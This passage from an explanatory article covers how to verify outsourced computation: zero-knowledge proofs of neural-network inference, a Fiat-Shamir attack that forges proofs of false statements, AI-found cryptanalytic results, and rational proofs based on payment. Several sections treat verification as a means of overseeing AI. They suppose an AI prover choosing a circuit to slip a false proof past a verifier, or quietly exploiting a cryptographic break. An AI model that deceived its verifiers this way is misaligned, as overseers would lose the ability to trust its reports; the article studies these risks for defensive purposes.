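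*How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, by Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, describes the modern recipe. Designers start with a protocol that is sound without cryptography and in which the prover's messages are whole polynomials, then replace each polynomial with a short commitment. Groth16, an older scheme built differently, has one of the shortest proofs and simplest checks. However large the computation, its proof is three elements of an elliptic-curve group, about 200 bytes in total, and the core of the check is two operations called pairings. The verifier still has to process the public input. For an input of about a million numbers, Campanelli and colleagues estimate that this can take a thousand times as much computation as the pairings. Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers from that setup can forge proofs.

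### Proving what a neural network computed

Neural networks suit such proofs because most of their work is multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications. Thaler showed in 2013 that a prover that already has the product can use sum-check to prove it correct, with extra work proportional to the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix.

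Real systems have much more overhead than this suggests because they have to commit to the network's weights, replace its fast approximate arithmetic with exact arithmetic in a finite field, and handle the steps between multiplications, which are not low-degree polynomials.

In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported proving a run of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, in under 25 seconds. They reported speed-ups of 279 and 185 times over two systems from 2024. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported producing a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took a few seconds.

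The 13-billion-parameter model does about 26 billion arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), so a modern data-centre processor can handle 2,000 tokens in about a second. Proving the run takes hundreds of times as long, perhaps over a thousand. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. Proving times have been falling quickly, so these figures from 2024 and 2025 are better read as upper limits than as current values.

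The proof shows that a network with particular committed weights produces a particular output on a particular input. This helps a customer who suspects the provider of running a cheaper model, but the customer also needs to know that the committed weights are those of the right model. If the model picks words at random, the statement being proved must also fix the random numbers.

A proof of inference shows that a particular model computed the output, not that the output is true. If a model replies that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the provider can produce a valid proof that the model gave that reply. Customers usually want a correct answer, and the proof assures them of one only as far as they have other reasons to trust the model.

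### A circuit that predicts the coins

The Fiat-Shamir step assumes that a fixed, public hash function can safely replace the verifier's fresh coin flips. Cryptographers can prove this only in an idealised model in which the hash function is completely random. They had known for two decades that the step can fail with real hash functions, but the only known examples were protocols designed to fail.

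In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a standard succinct argument based on GKR, in which the prover commits to part of the input and then proves the circuit's output. The attack works for every choice of hash function and doesn't require a flaw in the function.

The attack works because the circuit being checked can itself compute the hash. In a simplified version, the circuit has two outputs, and the prover falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier compares the line through the claimed outputs with the line through the true ones at a single point *r*, obtained by hashing the prover's commitment. The prover chooses a circuit that computes the commitment to its own input, hashes it to find *r*, and outputs *r* and *r* − 1. The line through these outputs is *r* − X, which is zero at *r*. If *r* is 7, for example, the true outputs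 are 7 and 6, but their line agrees with the line through 0 and 0 at the only point the verifier checks. Every later claim is true, so the prover can defend it honestly. If the verifier instead chose the point at random modulo 101 after the prover had committed, the same trick would work one time in 101.

For any circuit and any desired output, Khovratovich and his co-authors could even build a second circuit that gives the same results on every input, yet has a "proof" of the desired output that the verifier accepts. Testing the second circuit would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

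The interactive version of the protocol remains sound. The attack also requires a prover that can choose or rewrite the circuit, so someone who delegates their own program is much less exposed. An AI system that writes a program and then proves its output can choose the circuit. Using a hash function with more layers than the circuit blocks this attack, but other attacks might still work.

### When the prover is the better cryptographer

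An argument is sound only against provers that cannot break its cryptographic assumptions. It is reasonable to expect that a cloud company renting out servers cannot break them. This is more doubtful when the verifier uses the prover for its greater skill at hard mathematics, because breaking cryptography is also a hard mathematical problem.

Events in late 2026 made the worry more concrete. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), and Anthropic released its own refutation within hours. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies a formula built from clauses of three variables each. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for *n* variables and some fixed *c* > 0. The exponent in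 OpenAI's algorithm grows only as

*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*),

which eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*.

Two days later, Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to regard the Exponential Time Hypothesis as "toast", although he had not checked the proof himself. OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and two computer scientists had already posted simpler proofs. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine OpenAI's work but asked that nobody take their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Stefan Szeider, another specialist, expected the proof to survive but said people still had to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the claim in the paper, as Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar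 Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reported. By 28 November, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) had presented a further elementary refutation without treating the matter as open. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still called the results claims in December, and Guan and colleagues describe them as under review. The refutation is probably correct, but the reviewers have not announced a verdict.

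Even if the new algorithm is correct, it does not break a hash function. If the unstated constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent in its running time is about 967,000 for a formula with a million variables. A formula that describes a common hash function has tens of thousands of variables, so the algorithm would be far slower than a plain search for collisions, which takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps for a 256-bit hash. Fortnow also notes that the algorithm does not improve on known methods for many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

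A result about elliptic curves is more relevant to deployed arguments. On an elliptic curve, adding a point P to itself *k* times is easy, but finding *k* from P and the result, the *discrete logarithm problem*, seems very hard. Groth16 and many other SNARKs would be insecure if it were easy. OpenAI had told Williams that it was reasonably sure its result broke no encryption, Tamindir reported. A preprint by Akshima, Eike Kiltz and several co-authors, dated two days after the announcement, presents an algorithm for this problem whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the key length. Guan and colleagues list it as also under review and dependent on the ETH results. Such a theoretical speed-up may not help at the key sizes in use.

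*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, extends the method to some lattice problems. Lattices are the main candidates to replace elliptic curves once quantum computers arrive. The document claims no practical attack and has not been peer reviewed.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate quantum algorithm that unreleased Claude models had found. It attacks the structured lattices behind two American encryption standards. A group of outside cryptographers described the computing resources it needs as "galactic", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The group still expected improvements soon. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that it had used another Claude model to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature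 scheme.

Two days after the lattice papers, three US government offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that a US official said the warning from one of the offices, the National Security Agency, concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. The official did not say which companies had made the disclosures, and the details remain secret.

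As of early December 2026, no public result lets anyone forge a proof in a well-designed argument at normal key sizes. The secrecy of these discoveries is still a problem for the verifier. AI companies reported them to the government, but a dishonest prover would report nothing, and a forged proof can pass the same test as a genuine one. The evidence for the assumptions has also become weaker. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed several problems were hard. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find fast algorithms, which he noted is not mathematical evidence. Confidence in hash functions and elliptic curves also rests largely on failed attempts to break them, made by people who were not the strongest possible attackers.

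### Doing without cryptography

GKR needs no such assumption, provided the verifier tosses its own coins and asks its questions live. Guan and colleagues cite SNARGs' reliance on unproven assumptions as a reason to avoid them when overseeing AI systems.

Without cryptographic assumptions, the verifier needs more rounds and does more work. Chen and colleagues give both unconditional and cryptographic protocols for computations that consult an oracle. In the unconditional protocols, the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to the circuit's depth, and the verifier's time also increases with depth. The cryptographic protocol uses a fixed number of rounds, and its verifier's time hardly depends on the circuit's size. Each new verifier also has to question the prover again.

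Checking a neural network takes further work because the weights are part of the input, and a GKR verifier has to evaluate a polynomial that encodes the entire input. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the verifier must read all 13 billion, which is roughly as much work as producing one token. This is still far less work than rerunning the model for thousands of tokens, but the provider has to hand over the weights. With a cryptographic commitment, the provider can keep the weights secret and the verifier doesn't have to read them.

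Dropping cryptography can make the prover faster, because commitments take time to compute. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a state-of-the-art SNARG for large batches of hash computations, and replaced its commitments with a verifier that can rewind the prover to an earlier state. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. On the largest batch, proving time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds on a single processor core.

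## How can a payment take the place of a proof?

In an interactive proof or an argument, the verifier trusts an answer because the prover has passed a test. In *Rational Proofs* (2012), Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali replaced the test with a payment for the answer. Micali had helped invent interactive proofs in 1985.

They present the idea as a sequel to the fable. Centuries later, Merlin is tired of being poor and refuses to prove any more theorems for free, so Arthur offers him $1 for each one. Merlin resumes his proofs, but he still has to answer every round of questions. Arthur then realizes that he might not need to question a wizard who wants money. If the payment depends on the answer in the right way, Merlin will give the true answer because it pays best.

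Azar and Micali call such a protocol a *rational proof*. The prover is rational in the economist's sense, meaning that it does whatever brings it the highest payment on average. The verifier must be able to compute the payment in polynomial time and keep it within a fixed budget.

Suppose a company pays a planner more for a shorter delivery route. A planner who can find the shortest route will then provide it, even though the company can't confirm that no shorter one exists. Azar and Micali show that payment rules without coin tosses cover only problems like this one, where the verifier can score any proposed solution but cannot find the best. The verifier can't score a claim that a formula has exactly 5,000 solutions in this way. To pay for a count, the verifier needs randomness and a rule from weather forecasting.

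### Paying a forecaster to be honest

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier proposed a score to stop his colleagues at the US Weather Bureau from "playing the system". Under the scoring methods of the time, forecasters could often score better by announcing something other than what they expected. Brier's score adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to each outcome. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, the average penalty was 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

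A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. They warn that some intuitive rules fail this test. The linear rule, for example, pays the forecaster the probability that she gave to whatever happened. If she believes that the chance of rain is 70% and reports *q*, she expects

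0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*.

That comes to 0.58 for an honest report and 0.70 for claiming to be certain of rain, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a strictly proper rule in 1952 that uses the logarithm of the probability. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens owes an infinite amount. Brier's rule is also strictly proper, but its scores are bounded, so Azar and Micali chose it. Brier's score is a penalty, so lower scores are better, as in most of the recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Azar and Micali needed a payment, so they pay 2 minus the penalty, which always lies between 0 and 2.

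### One message and one random setting

A count can be turned into a forecast. A formula with *n* variables has 2<sup>n</sup> settings, and if *y* of them satisfy it, a random setting does so with probability *y*/2<sup>n</sup>. A prover that can count the solutions knows this probability exactly. The verifier doesn't, but it can easily try one random setting and see what happens. The protocol has a single message:

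1. The prover reports a count *y*, and the verifier calculates *q* = *y*/2<sup>n</sup>.
2. The verifier sets every variable by tossing a coin and evaluates the formula.
3. It pays the prover 2 − 2(1 − *q*)² if the setting satisfies the formula and 2 − 2*q*² if it doesn't.
4. It takes *y* as the answer.

Suppose that the true fraction of satisfying settings is *p*. A prover that reports *q* then expects

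*p*[2 − 2(1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[2 − 2*q*²]
= 2 − 2(*p* − 2*pq* + *q*²)
= 2 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The term 2*p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the formula, so the prover cannot change it. A false report lowers the prover's average payment by 2(*p* − *q*)², so only the true count earns the highest average payment.

The formula "x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub> or x<sub>3</sub>" is false only when all three variables are false, so seven of its eight settings satisfy it. In dollars, the payments are:

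| Reported count | Payment if the random setting satisfies the formula | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.00000 | 0.00000 | 1.75000 |
| 7 | 1.96875 | 0.46875 | 1.78125 |
| 6 | 1.87500 | 0.87500 | 1.75000 |
| 4 | 1.50000 | 1.50000 | 1.50000 |

A prover that reports 8 will usually earn more than an honest one, because it gets the full $2 seven times out of eight. But it has to report before the coin tosses, when reporting 7 has the higher expected payment.

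A prover that dislikes risk might still prefer the certain $1.50 for reporting 4. A construction in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) avoids this problem, although it was devised for another purpose. The verifier turns the payment into the probability of winning a fixed prize. In the example, reporting 7 would win the prize with probability 89% and reporting 4 with probability 75%. The prover then only has to prefer winning to not winning.

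### Why the best report is the true one

A lottery ticket gives some intuition for the squares in Brier's rule. *Algorithmic incentives* (Hardesty, 2012) describes a party with 20 possible guests and conditions on who may come together. There are 1,048,576 possible guest lists, and Arthur wants to know how many meet the conditions. He offers Merlin a ticket that pays $1,048,576 if a randomly chosen list meets them. If 300 lists meet the conditions, the ticket is worth $300 on average, so Arthur can infer the count from Merlin's bid.

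Hardesty adds that the details are more complicated. For example, Merlin is the only bidder, so he has no reason to offer $300 when $1 would win the ticket. Arthur can solve this by asking Merlin what the ticket is worth and then drawing a price at random. If the price is no higher than Merlin's figure, Merlin buys at that price. Merlin does best by telling the truth, because he would miss some bargains if he stated too low a value and would sometimes overpay if he stated too high a value.

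Brier's rule works in the same way. Gneiting and Raftery present a 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish that describes proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events as mixtures of simple decisions like this one, each with its own price. Brier's rule gives every price the same weight. For the formula with seven solutions, a ticket that pays $4 is worth $3.50. If the prover reports 6, it will buy only at prices up to $3.00. A random price between $0 and $4 falls between $3.00 and $3.50 one time in eight, and the prover then misses an average profit of 25 cents. The lie therefore costs it 25/8 = 3.125 cents on average, which matches the difference between reporting 7 and reporting 6 in the table.

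### What the verifier saves

For a formula with 300 variables, sum-check takes 300 rounds and up to 400 kilobytes of messages. In the rational proof, the prover sends one number of at most 301 binary digits, which fits in 38 bytes. The verifier evaluates the formula once and does a little arithmetic, so its work grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

The honest prover also has less to do than in sum-check. It still has to count the solutions, which may be infeasible, but it can use any method that gives the right count, and it doesn't have to produce the intermediate polynomials.

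The protocol covers every counting problem in #P, because one can translate each of them into counting the solutions of a formula and then translate the count back. Merlin could have used the protocol to stay out of prison. If asked how many peaceful seatings there are, he would have answered "0", and because no randomly chosen seating would have been peaceful, he would have collected the full $2.

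### An answer without a certificate

At the end of a rational proof, the verifier has an answer but has not checked it. In the example, the prover reports 7, and the verifier tries a random setting that satisfies the formula and pays the prover $1.97. The trial shows only that the formula has at least one solution. Azar and Micali write that Arthur, the verifier, "does not verify" the computation, and they say that the certificate that comes with the answer has length zero.

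The verifier infers that the count is right by assuming that the prover can compute it and wants the highest average payment. If both assumptions are true, the count is certain to be correct, whereas an interactive proof leaves a small chance of error. If either is false, the verifier gets no warning. For example, the prover's program may have a bug, or a third party may have paid the prover $10 to report 6. The verifier would almost certainly reject the false count in sum-check, but in a rational proof it accepts the count and pays slightly less on average than it would for the true one, a difference Azar described to Hardesty.

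The verifier can't detect the lie from the size of the payments either. A prover that honestly reports 4 solutions out of 8 earns $1.50, and so does one that reports 4 when the true count is 7.

For the same reason, the verifier cannot use the result to convince anyone else. Someone who later looked at the record would see a number and a payment. To believe the number, they would need to know what the prover could compute and that nobody had offered it more money for a different answer.

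The mathematics does not require money. Azar and Micali point out that the prover could be any process that outputs the message with the highest expected score, and that self-interest is only one reason a process might do this. The verifier still needs reason to believe that the prover is such a process.

The verifier could avoid these assumptions by trying many random settings and estimating the count itself. To find the fraction of satisfying settings to within *e*, with 95% confidence, it needs about 1/*e*² trials. An accuracy of one percentage point therefore takes about 10,000 trials, which is more than enough to catch a prover that reports 4 solutions out of 8 when there are 7. But sampling is impractical for getting an exact count. With 20 variables, telling one count from the next requires an accuracy of about one in two million. That takes more than four trillion trials, while checking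 every setting takes only 1,048,576.

The verifier in a rational proof makes just one trial and uses it to set the payment rather than to estimate the count. All the precision comes from the prover's knowledge. But the incentive to be precise can be very weak, since a miscount by one lowers the prover's average payment by only 2/4<sup>n</sup>.

### When a lie today pays tomorrow

The simplest question a verifier can pay a prover to answer is whether more than half of a formula's true/false settings satisfy it. In a protocol that Musatov and Potapov describe, the prover answers yes or no, the verifier tries one random setting, and the prover earns $1 if the result agrees with its answer. Seven of the eight settings satisfy "x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub> or x<sub>3</sub>", so "yes" earns 87.5 cents on average and "no" earns 12.5 cents. Some questions can't be settled by one such count, because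 the verifier can't evaluate its own random sample.

Now suppose that the verifier has an enormous family of formulas and wants to know whether most of them are true in more than half of their settings. It can pick a formula at random, but if the formula is large, it can't tell whether that formula has enough solutions. It has to ask the prover again. With formulas of three variables standing in for larger ones, the conversation might go like this:

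1. The prover answers the question about the whole family, and says yes.
2. The verifier picks one formula at random and asks how many solutions it has.
3. The prover reports a count, and the verifier pays for it by half of Brier's rule, so that the payment is at most $1.
4. The verifier pays a bonus if the reported count agrees with the prover's first answer, which here means a count above 4.

Azar and Micali point out that a prover may give up some profit now to earn more later. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer because 90% of the formulas have more than four solutions, but the verifier happens to pick one with exactly four. An honest prover reports 4 and loses the bonus. A prover that reports 5 instead gets the bonus and gives up an average of (1/8)² = 1/64 of a dollar, or about 1.56 cents. If the bonus is $1, the prover earns more by lying.

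Their remedy is to make tomorrow's payments very small. Let *D* be the smallest expected loss from lying in any one round, when each payment is at most $1. The verifier multiplies the second payment by

*r* = *D*/(1 + *D*),

the third by *r*², and so on. Even if the prover earned the maximum in every later round, those payments would add up to less than

*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r*/(1 − *r*) = *D*.

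Lying now therefore always costs the prover more than it can gain later. In the example, *D* is 1/64 and *r* is 1/65, so the bonus shrinks to about 1.54 cents, just less than the cost of the lie. The prover therefore reports 4 and gives up the bonus. Because it now counts honestly whichever formula the verifier picks, answering "yes" earns the bonus 90% of the time and "no" only 10%. This gives the prover a reason to answer the first question truthfully too.

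The order of the questions also matters. In Azar and Micali's sketch, the question about the whole family comes last. This works if a separate Merlin answers each question, as in their initial setup. But when they replace the group with a single Merlin, he already knows which formula Arthur picked and could tailor his last answer to it. Musatov and Potapov avoid this by asking the prover about the family first, as in the example. They also use a somewhat steeper discount.

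Discounting also lets the verifier combine many questions. Suppose the verifier's program asks the prover a series of questions, each depending on the earlier answers. The prover can supply all the answers in its first message and then defend them in parallel, so the whole series takes no more rounds than a single question. The verifier gives each answer much less weight in the payment than the one before it, so the first lie would cost the prover more than all the later answers could earn.

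### How far payments reach

Azar and Micali proved that rational proofs with a fixed number of rounds can handle exactly the *counting hierarchy*, the series of classes formed by nesting "more than half" questions inside one another to any fixed depth. The exact relation between depth and rounds is still open. A question nested *k* deep needs at most *k* rounds, but *k* rounds may be enough for questions nested up to 2*k* + 1 deep.

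Interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds can only handle problems within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whatever that number is. With payment, one message from the prover is enough for any problem in the hierarchy, because Seinosuke Toda showed in 1991 that a single count is enough to decide any of them. So unless the hierarchy collapses, one-round rational proofs can handle problems that no interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds can.

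This advantage disappears when the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, because rational proofs then cover exactly PSPACE, the same class as interactive proofs. They cover all of PSPACE because the verifier can pay $1 for an interactive proof that it accepts. The prover chooses whether to prove the claim or its negation, and it can earn the dollar reliably only by proving the true one.

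Like interactive proofs, rational proofs cover no more than PSPACE, because a computer can search the tree of possible conversations using a polynomial amount of memory. In a rational proof, each path through the tree ends in a payment instead of a verdict. Payments therefore save rounds and effort, but they do not extend what one prover can establish. Azar and Micali described a similar limit on one-round proofs in a talk. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) showed that several paid provers who cannot talk to each other can establish more than a single prover can.

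### The two kinds of proof compared

An interactive proof needs separate guarantees of completeness and soundness, because the prover always argues that the claim is true. In a rational proof, the prover may answer yes or no, and the verifier accepts whichever answer the prover gives. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) therefore replaces both guarantees with one number, the *utility gap*, which is the smallest amount of expected payment that a prover loses by giving a wrong answer. Other papers call much the same quantity the *reward gap*.

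| | Interactive proof | Rational proof |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the prover | None for soundness: it may be malicious and have unlimited computing power | It can work out the answer and wants the highest expected payment |
| What the verifier ends up with | A claim that has passed a test, with a known bound on the chance that a false claim would pass | An answer that is right if the assumptions hold, with no separate evidence for it |
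| What happens if the prover gives a wrong answer | The verifier almost certainly rejects it | The verifier accepts it and pays less on average |
| Rounds needed to count a formula's solutions | One per variable in sum-check | One |
| Reach with a fixed number of rounds | Within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | The counting hierarchy |
| Reach with polynomially many rounds | PSPACE | PSPACE |

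## When is the difference in payment large enough to matter?

In the counting protocol, a prover loses very little by reporting a count that is wrong by one. With 20 variables and a top payment of $2, its average payment falls by 2 × 2<sup>−40</sup> of a dollar. Even if the verifier raises the top payment to $2 million, the prover loses less than two millionths of a dollar on average.

Campanelli and colleagues define the reward gap as the smallest average loss from a wrong answer, taken over all inputs of a given length and all provers that are certain to answer wrongly. A prover that answers wrongly with probability ε loses at least ε times the gap on average. The verifier can enlarge any gap by scaling up every payment, so it is more useful to measure the gap as a fraction of the largest payment. In this example, that fraction is 2<sup>−40</sup>.

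The prover's loss grows with the square of its error. If the top payment is $2 and the prover ignores losses below one cent, its count may be off by up to 7% of all settings, or about 74,000. The verifier could reach that accuracy alone, with 95% confidence, by trying about 200 random settings. With a top payment of $2, the rational proof is therefore better than sampling only if the prover cares about losses much smaller than a cent.

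### Gaps that shrink more slowly

The difference in payment is so small because the question concerns exponentially many settings. In 2013, Azar and Micali turned to smaller problems and designed "super-efficient" rational proofs, most of which need only a logarithmic-time verifier. *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (Azar, 2014) gives the details.

The simplest of these protocols asks whether at least *k* of *n* stored bits are 1. The prover reports how many are 1, and the verifier reads one random bit and pays by Brier's rule. If the top payment is $2, misreporting the count by one lowers the prover's expected payment by $2/*n*². For 1,000 bits, that is one millionth of the top payment.

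The protocol extends to circuits with several layers of *threshold gates*, which output 1 if at least *k* of their inputs are 1. The prover reports how many of the final gate's inputs are 1. The verifier picks one of the gate's inputs at random, asks for the same count at the gate that produced it, and repeats this until it reaches a stored bit. As in the discounted protocol for nested questions, the verifier scales the payments so that the prover can't earn more at one layer than it loses by lying at another. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of these gates can divide whole numbers and multiply long lists of them.

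Azar's budget for a circuit with *n* inputs and *d* layers grows as *n*<sup>2d</sup>. This is polynomial for fixed *d*, but it can still be far more than anyone could pay. With 1,000 inputs and three layers, it is on the order of 10<sup>18</sup> times the loss that the verifier wants to impose.

Another protocol handles any polynomial-time computation. The prover writes down the value of every gate in the circuit and must fix this record before the verifier picks a gate at random. The verifier reads that gate's inputs and output and pays $1,000 if they are consistent. If the final output is wrong, at least one gate must fail this test, so a wrong answer lowers the expected payment by at least $1,000 divided by the number of gates. For a circuit with 1.7 billion gates, that minimum is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

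Azar uses similar payments to learn whether a formula, a list of clauses that must all be true, has a solution. The prover sends the setting of the variables that satisfies the most clauses, along with the number it satisfies. The verifier pays $1,000 if the setting satisfies a randomly chosen clause, plus a small payment under Brier's rule for the reported number. For the clauses "x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>", "not x<sub>1</sub>" and "not x<sub>2</sub>", no setting satisfies all three. The best settings satisfy two and earn $667 on average from the first payment, while setting both variables to true satisfies one and earns $333. The verifier learns from a single message that the formula has no solution.

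Azar also shows that, under standard assumptions, one-message proofs with a polynomial budget cannot handle the counting problems in #P. A cleverer payment rule therefore cannot fix the tiny gap in the one-message counting protocol, but more rounds can. The verifier can run sum-check and pay $1 only if it accepts, so a prover that defends a false count loses nearly the whole dollar.

### A gap that stays the same

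*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* describes protocols in which the difference in payment does not shrink as the input grows. The paper's "utility gap" is the inverse of this difference, so a smaller utility gap means a stronger incentive. The verifier can read the whole input, but it has only logarithmic memory and tosses only a logarithmic number of coins.

For an NP problem, such as whether a formula has a solution, a prover that answers "no" receives half the full payment and the protocol ends. If it answers "yes", it must send a proof, and it receives the full payment if the verifier accepts and nothing otherwise. Because the verifier has limited memory, it may accept a false proof up to a third of the time.

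Suppose the top payment is $6. If the formula has a solution, a prover that says "no" gives up about $3. If it has none, a prover that says "yes" earns at most $2 on average instead of a certain $3. A wrong answer therefore costs the prover at least $1, one sixth of the top payment, however long the formula is. When a question depends on the answers to several NP problems, this loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of problems.

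The next table shows how much the top payment must be before a wrong answer is sure to cost the prover $1 on average.

| Protocol | Messages from the prover | Gap as a fraction of the top payment | Top payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting solutions, 20 variables | 1 | 2<sup>−40</sup> | $1.1 trillion |
| Testing one gate of 1.7 billion | 1 | 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | $1.7 billion |
| Counting the 1s among 1,000 bits | 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | $1 million |
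| An NP problem, with half pay for "no" | 1 | 1/6 | $6 |
| Sum-check with a large prime, 20 variables, paid on acceptance | 20, plus the claimed count | Almost 1 | Just over $1 |

With some payment rules, the verifier need not assume anything about the prover's motives. *Efficient Rational Proofs* shows that a verifier can turn a rational proof into a classical one if the best average payment on every true instance exceeds the best average payment on every false one by a clear margin. The verifier replaces each payment with a lottery for a fixed prize, ignores the prover's answer, and counts each win as an acceptance. It repeats the protocol until the two cases are easy to distinguish. In the $6 protocol, no prover can average more than $3 when the formula has no solution, while an honest prover averages about $6 when it has one. An average near $6 is therefore evidence of a solution even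 if the prover is malicious. An average near $3 doesn't show that there is no solution, because a prover can always earn $3 by saying "no", even when one exists.

A large reward gap alone does not allow this conversion. The earlier protocol pays the prover $1 if a random setting agrees with its answer about the majority. A wrong answer earns 75 cents less on average than the right one, whether seven of the eight settings satisfy the formula or only one does. But the right answer earns an average of 87.5 cents in both cases, so the verifier can't use the honest prover's average earnings to determine which answer is right.

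### Paying for the work

The reward gap does not account for what the prover spends finding the answer. In the $6 protocol, a prover can say "no" to every question and collect $3 each time without looking for a solution. If one formula in ten has a solution, searching earns it an extra 30 cents per formula on average. If each search costs $1, the prover is better off not searching.

A prover that skips the work saves its cost, *C*, and is wrong with some probability ε. Payment guarantees that the work is worthwhile only if

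ε × gap > *C*.

A prover with a good default guess has a small ε, so the verifier has to pay the most for careful work when the usual answer is nearly always right. Azar makes a related point about default answers and requires the difference in payment to exceed the whole cost of the computation.

The cost of effort also matters in a protocol for circuits by Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*. The prover claims an output, and the two parties then work back towards the input:

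1. The prover states the two values that entered the last gate.
2. The verifier checks that the gate turns these values into the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks one of the two values at random, and the prover now has to defend that value in the same way.
4. When the verifier reaches an input, it looks up the true value. It pays the prover only if every check has succeeded.

The small circuit used earlier multiplies 3 by 5 and 2 by 7 and adds the products to get 29. Suppose the prover claims 31 and says the products are 15 and 16. If the verifier picks the 16, the prover says it came from 2 and 8. The verifier finds the lie only if it picks the 16 and then the 8, which happens one time in four.

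If a gate's output is false but the gate passes the check, at least one of its stated inputs must be false. The verifier therefore moves to a false input with probability at least one half at each gate, and catches the lie with probability at least 2<sup>−d</sup> in a circuit of depth *d*. At depth 20, this worst-case bound is one chance in 1,048,576, so the payment must exceed about a million times the effort that a wrong answer saves. An honest prover passes every check, so the verifier would pay more than $1 million each time for work worth $1. A fine for failing a check could replace most of this payment, if the prover could pay the fine.

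Campanelli and Gennaro's protocol lacks GKR's polynomial encoding, so a lie can stay on one path through the circuit. For a circuit of depth 20 with one output and two inputs per gate, the verifier would have to repeat the protocol about 4.8 million times to catch such a lie with 99% probability. That circuit has at most about a million gates, so the verifier would do less work by running it directly.

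The bound is too pessimistic for some provers. To confine a lie to one path, the prover generally has to know the correct values everywhere else. A prover bribed to change one answer can do the computation and then lie this way, but a prover that has skipped the computation will usually state many wrong values, so the verifier is more likely to find one.

### Many quick answers

Raising the payment doesn't always make careful work worthwhile. Suppose a company offers many tasks, each of which is to count the 1s in a list of 1,000 bits. An honest prover takes about 1,000 steps to read one list and earns at most $2 for it under Brier's rule. Another prover reports 500 for every list without reading any of them. This is a report of one half, which earns exactly $1.50 whichever bit the verifier draws. If each report takes one step, this prover earns $1,500 in the time the honest prover takes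 to earn at most $2.

Campanelli and Gennaro showed that several earlier rational proofs have this weakness. When a prover with limited time computes a careful answer, it gives up the payments it could have collected for quick answers. Doubling all the payments also doubles the amount it gives up. Subtracting $1.50 from each payment would make reporting 500 worthless, but if most lists contained about 100 ones, a prover could report 100 every time and still earn almost as much per list as an honest prover.

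Volunteer computing projects such as Folding@Home face this problem, because participants earn points for completed tasks and can choose how many to take on. Campanelli and Gennaro call a rational proof *sequentially composable* if a prover can't earn noticeably more than the payment for one honestly completed task by spreading the same effort, or less, over many tasks. A proof meets this condition if a prover's share of the full payment never exceeds its share of the full work, so that a prover that does a tenth of the work earns at most about a tenth of the pay.

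All-or-nothing payments can achieve this under two conditions:

- **Wrong answers rarely earn the payment.** A verifier that catches one lie in a million pays nearly full price for worthless answers. It needs a stronger test, or it must recompute some answers itself.
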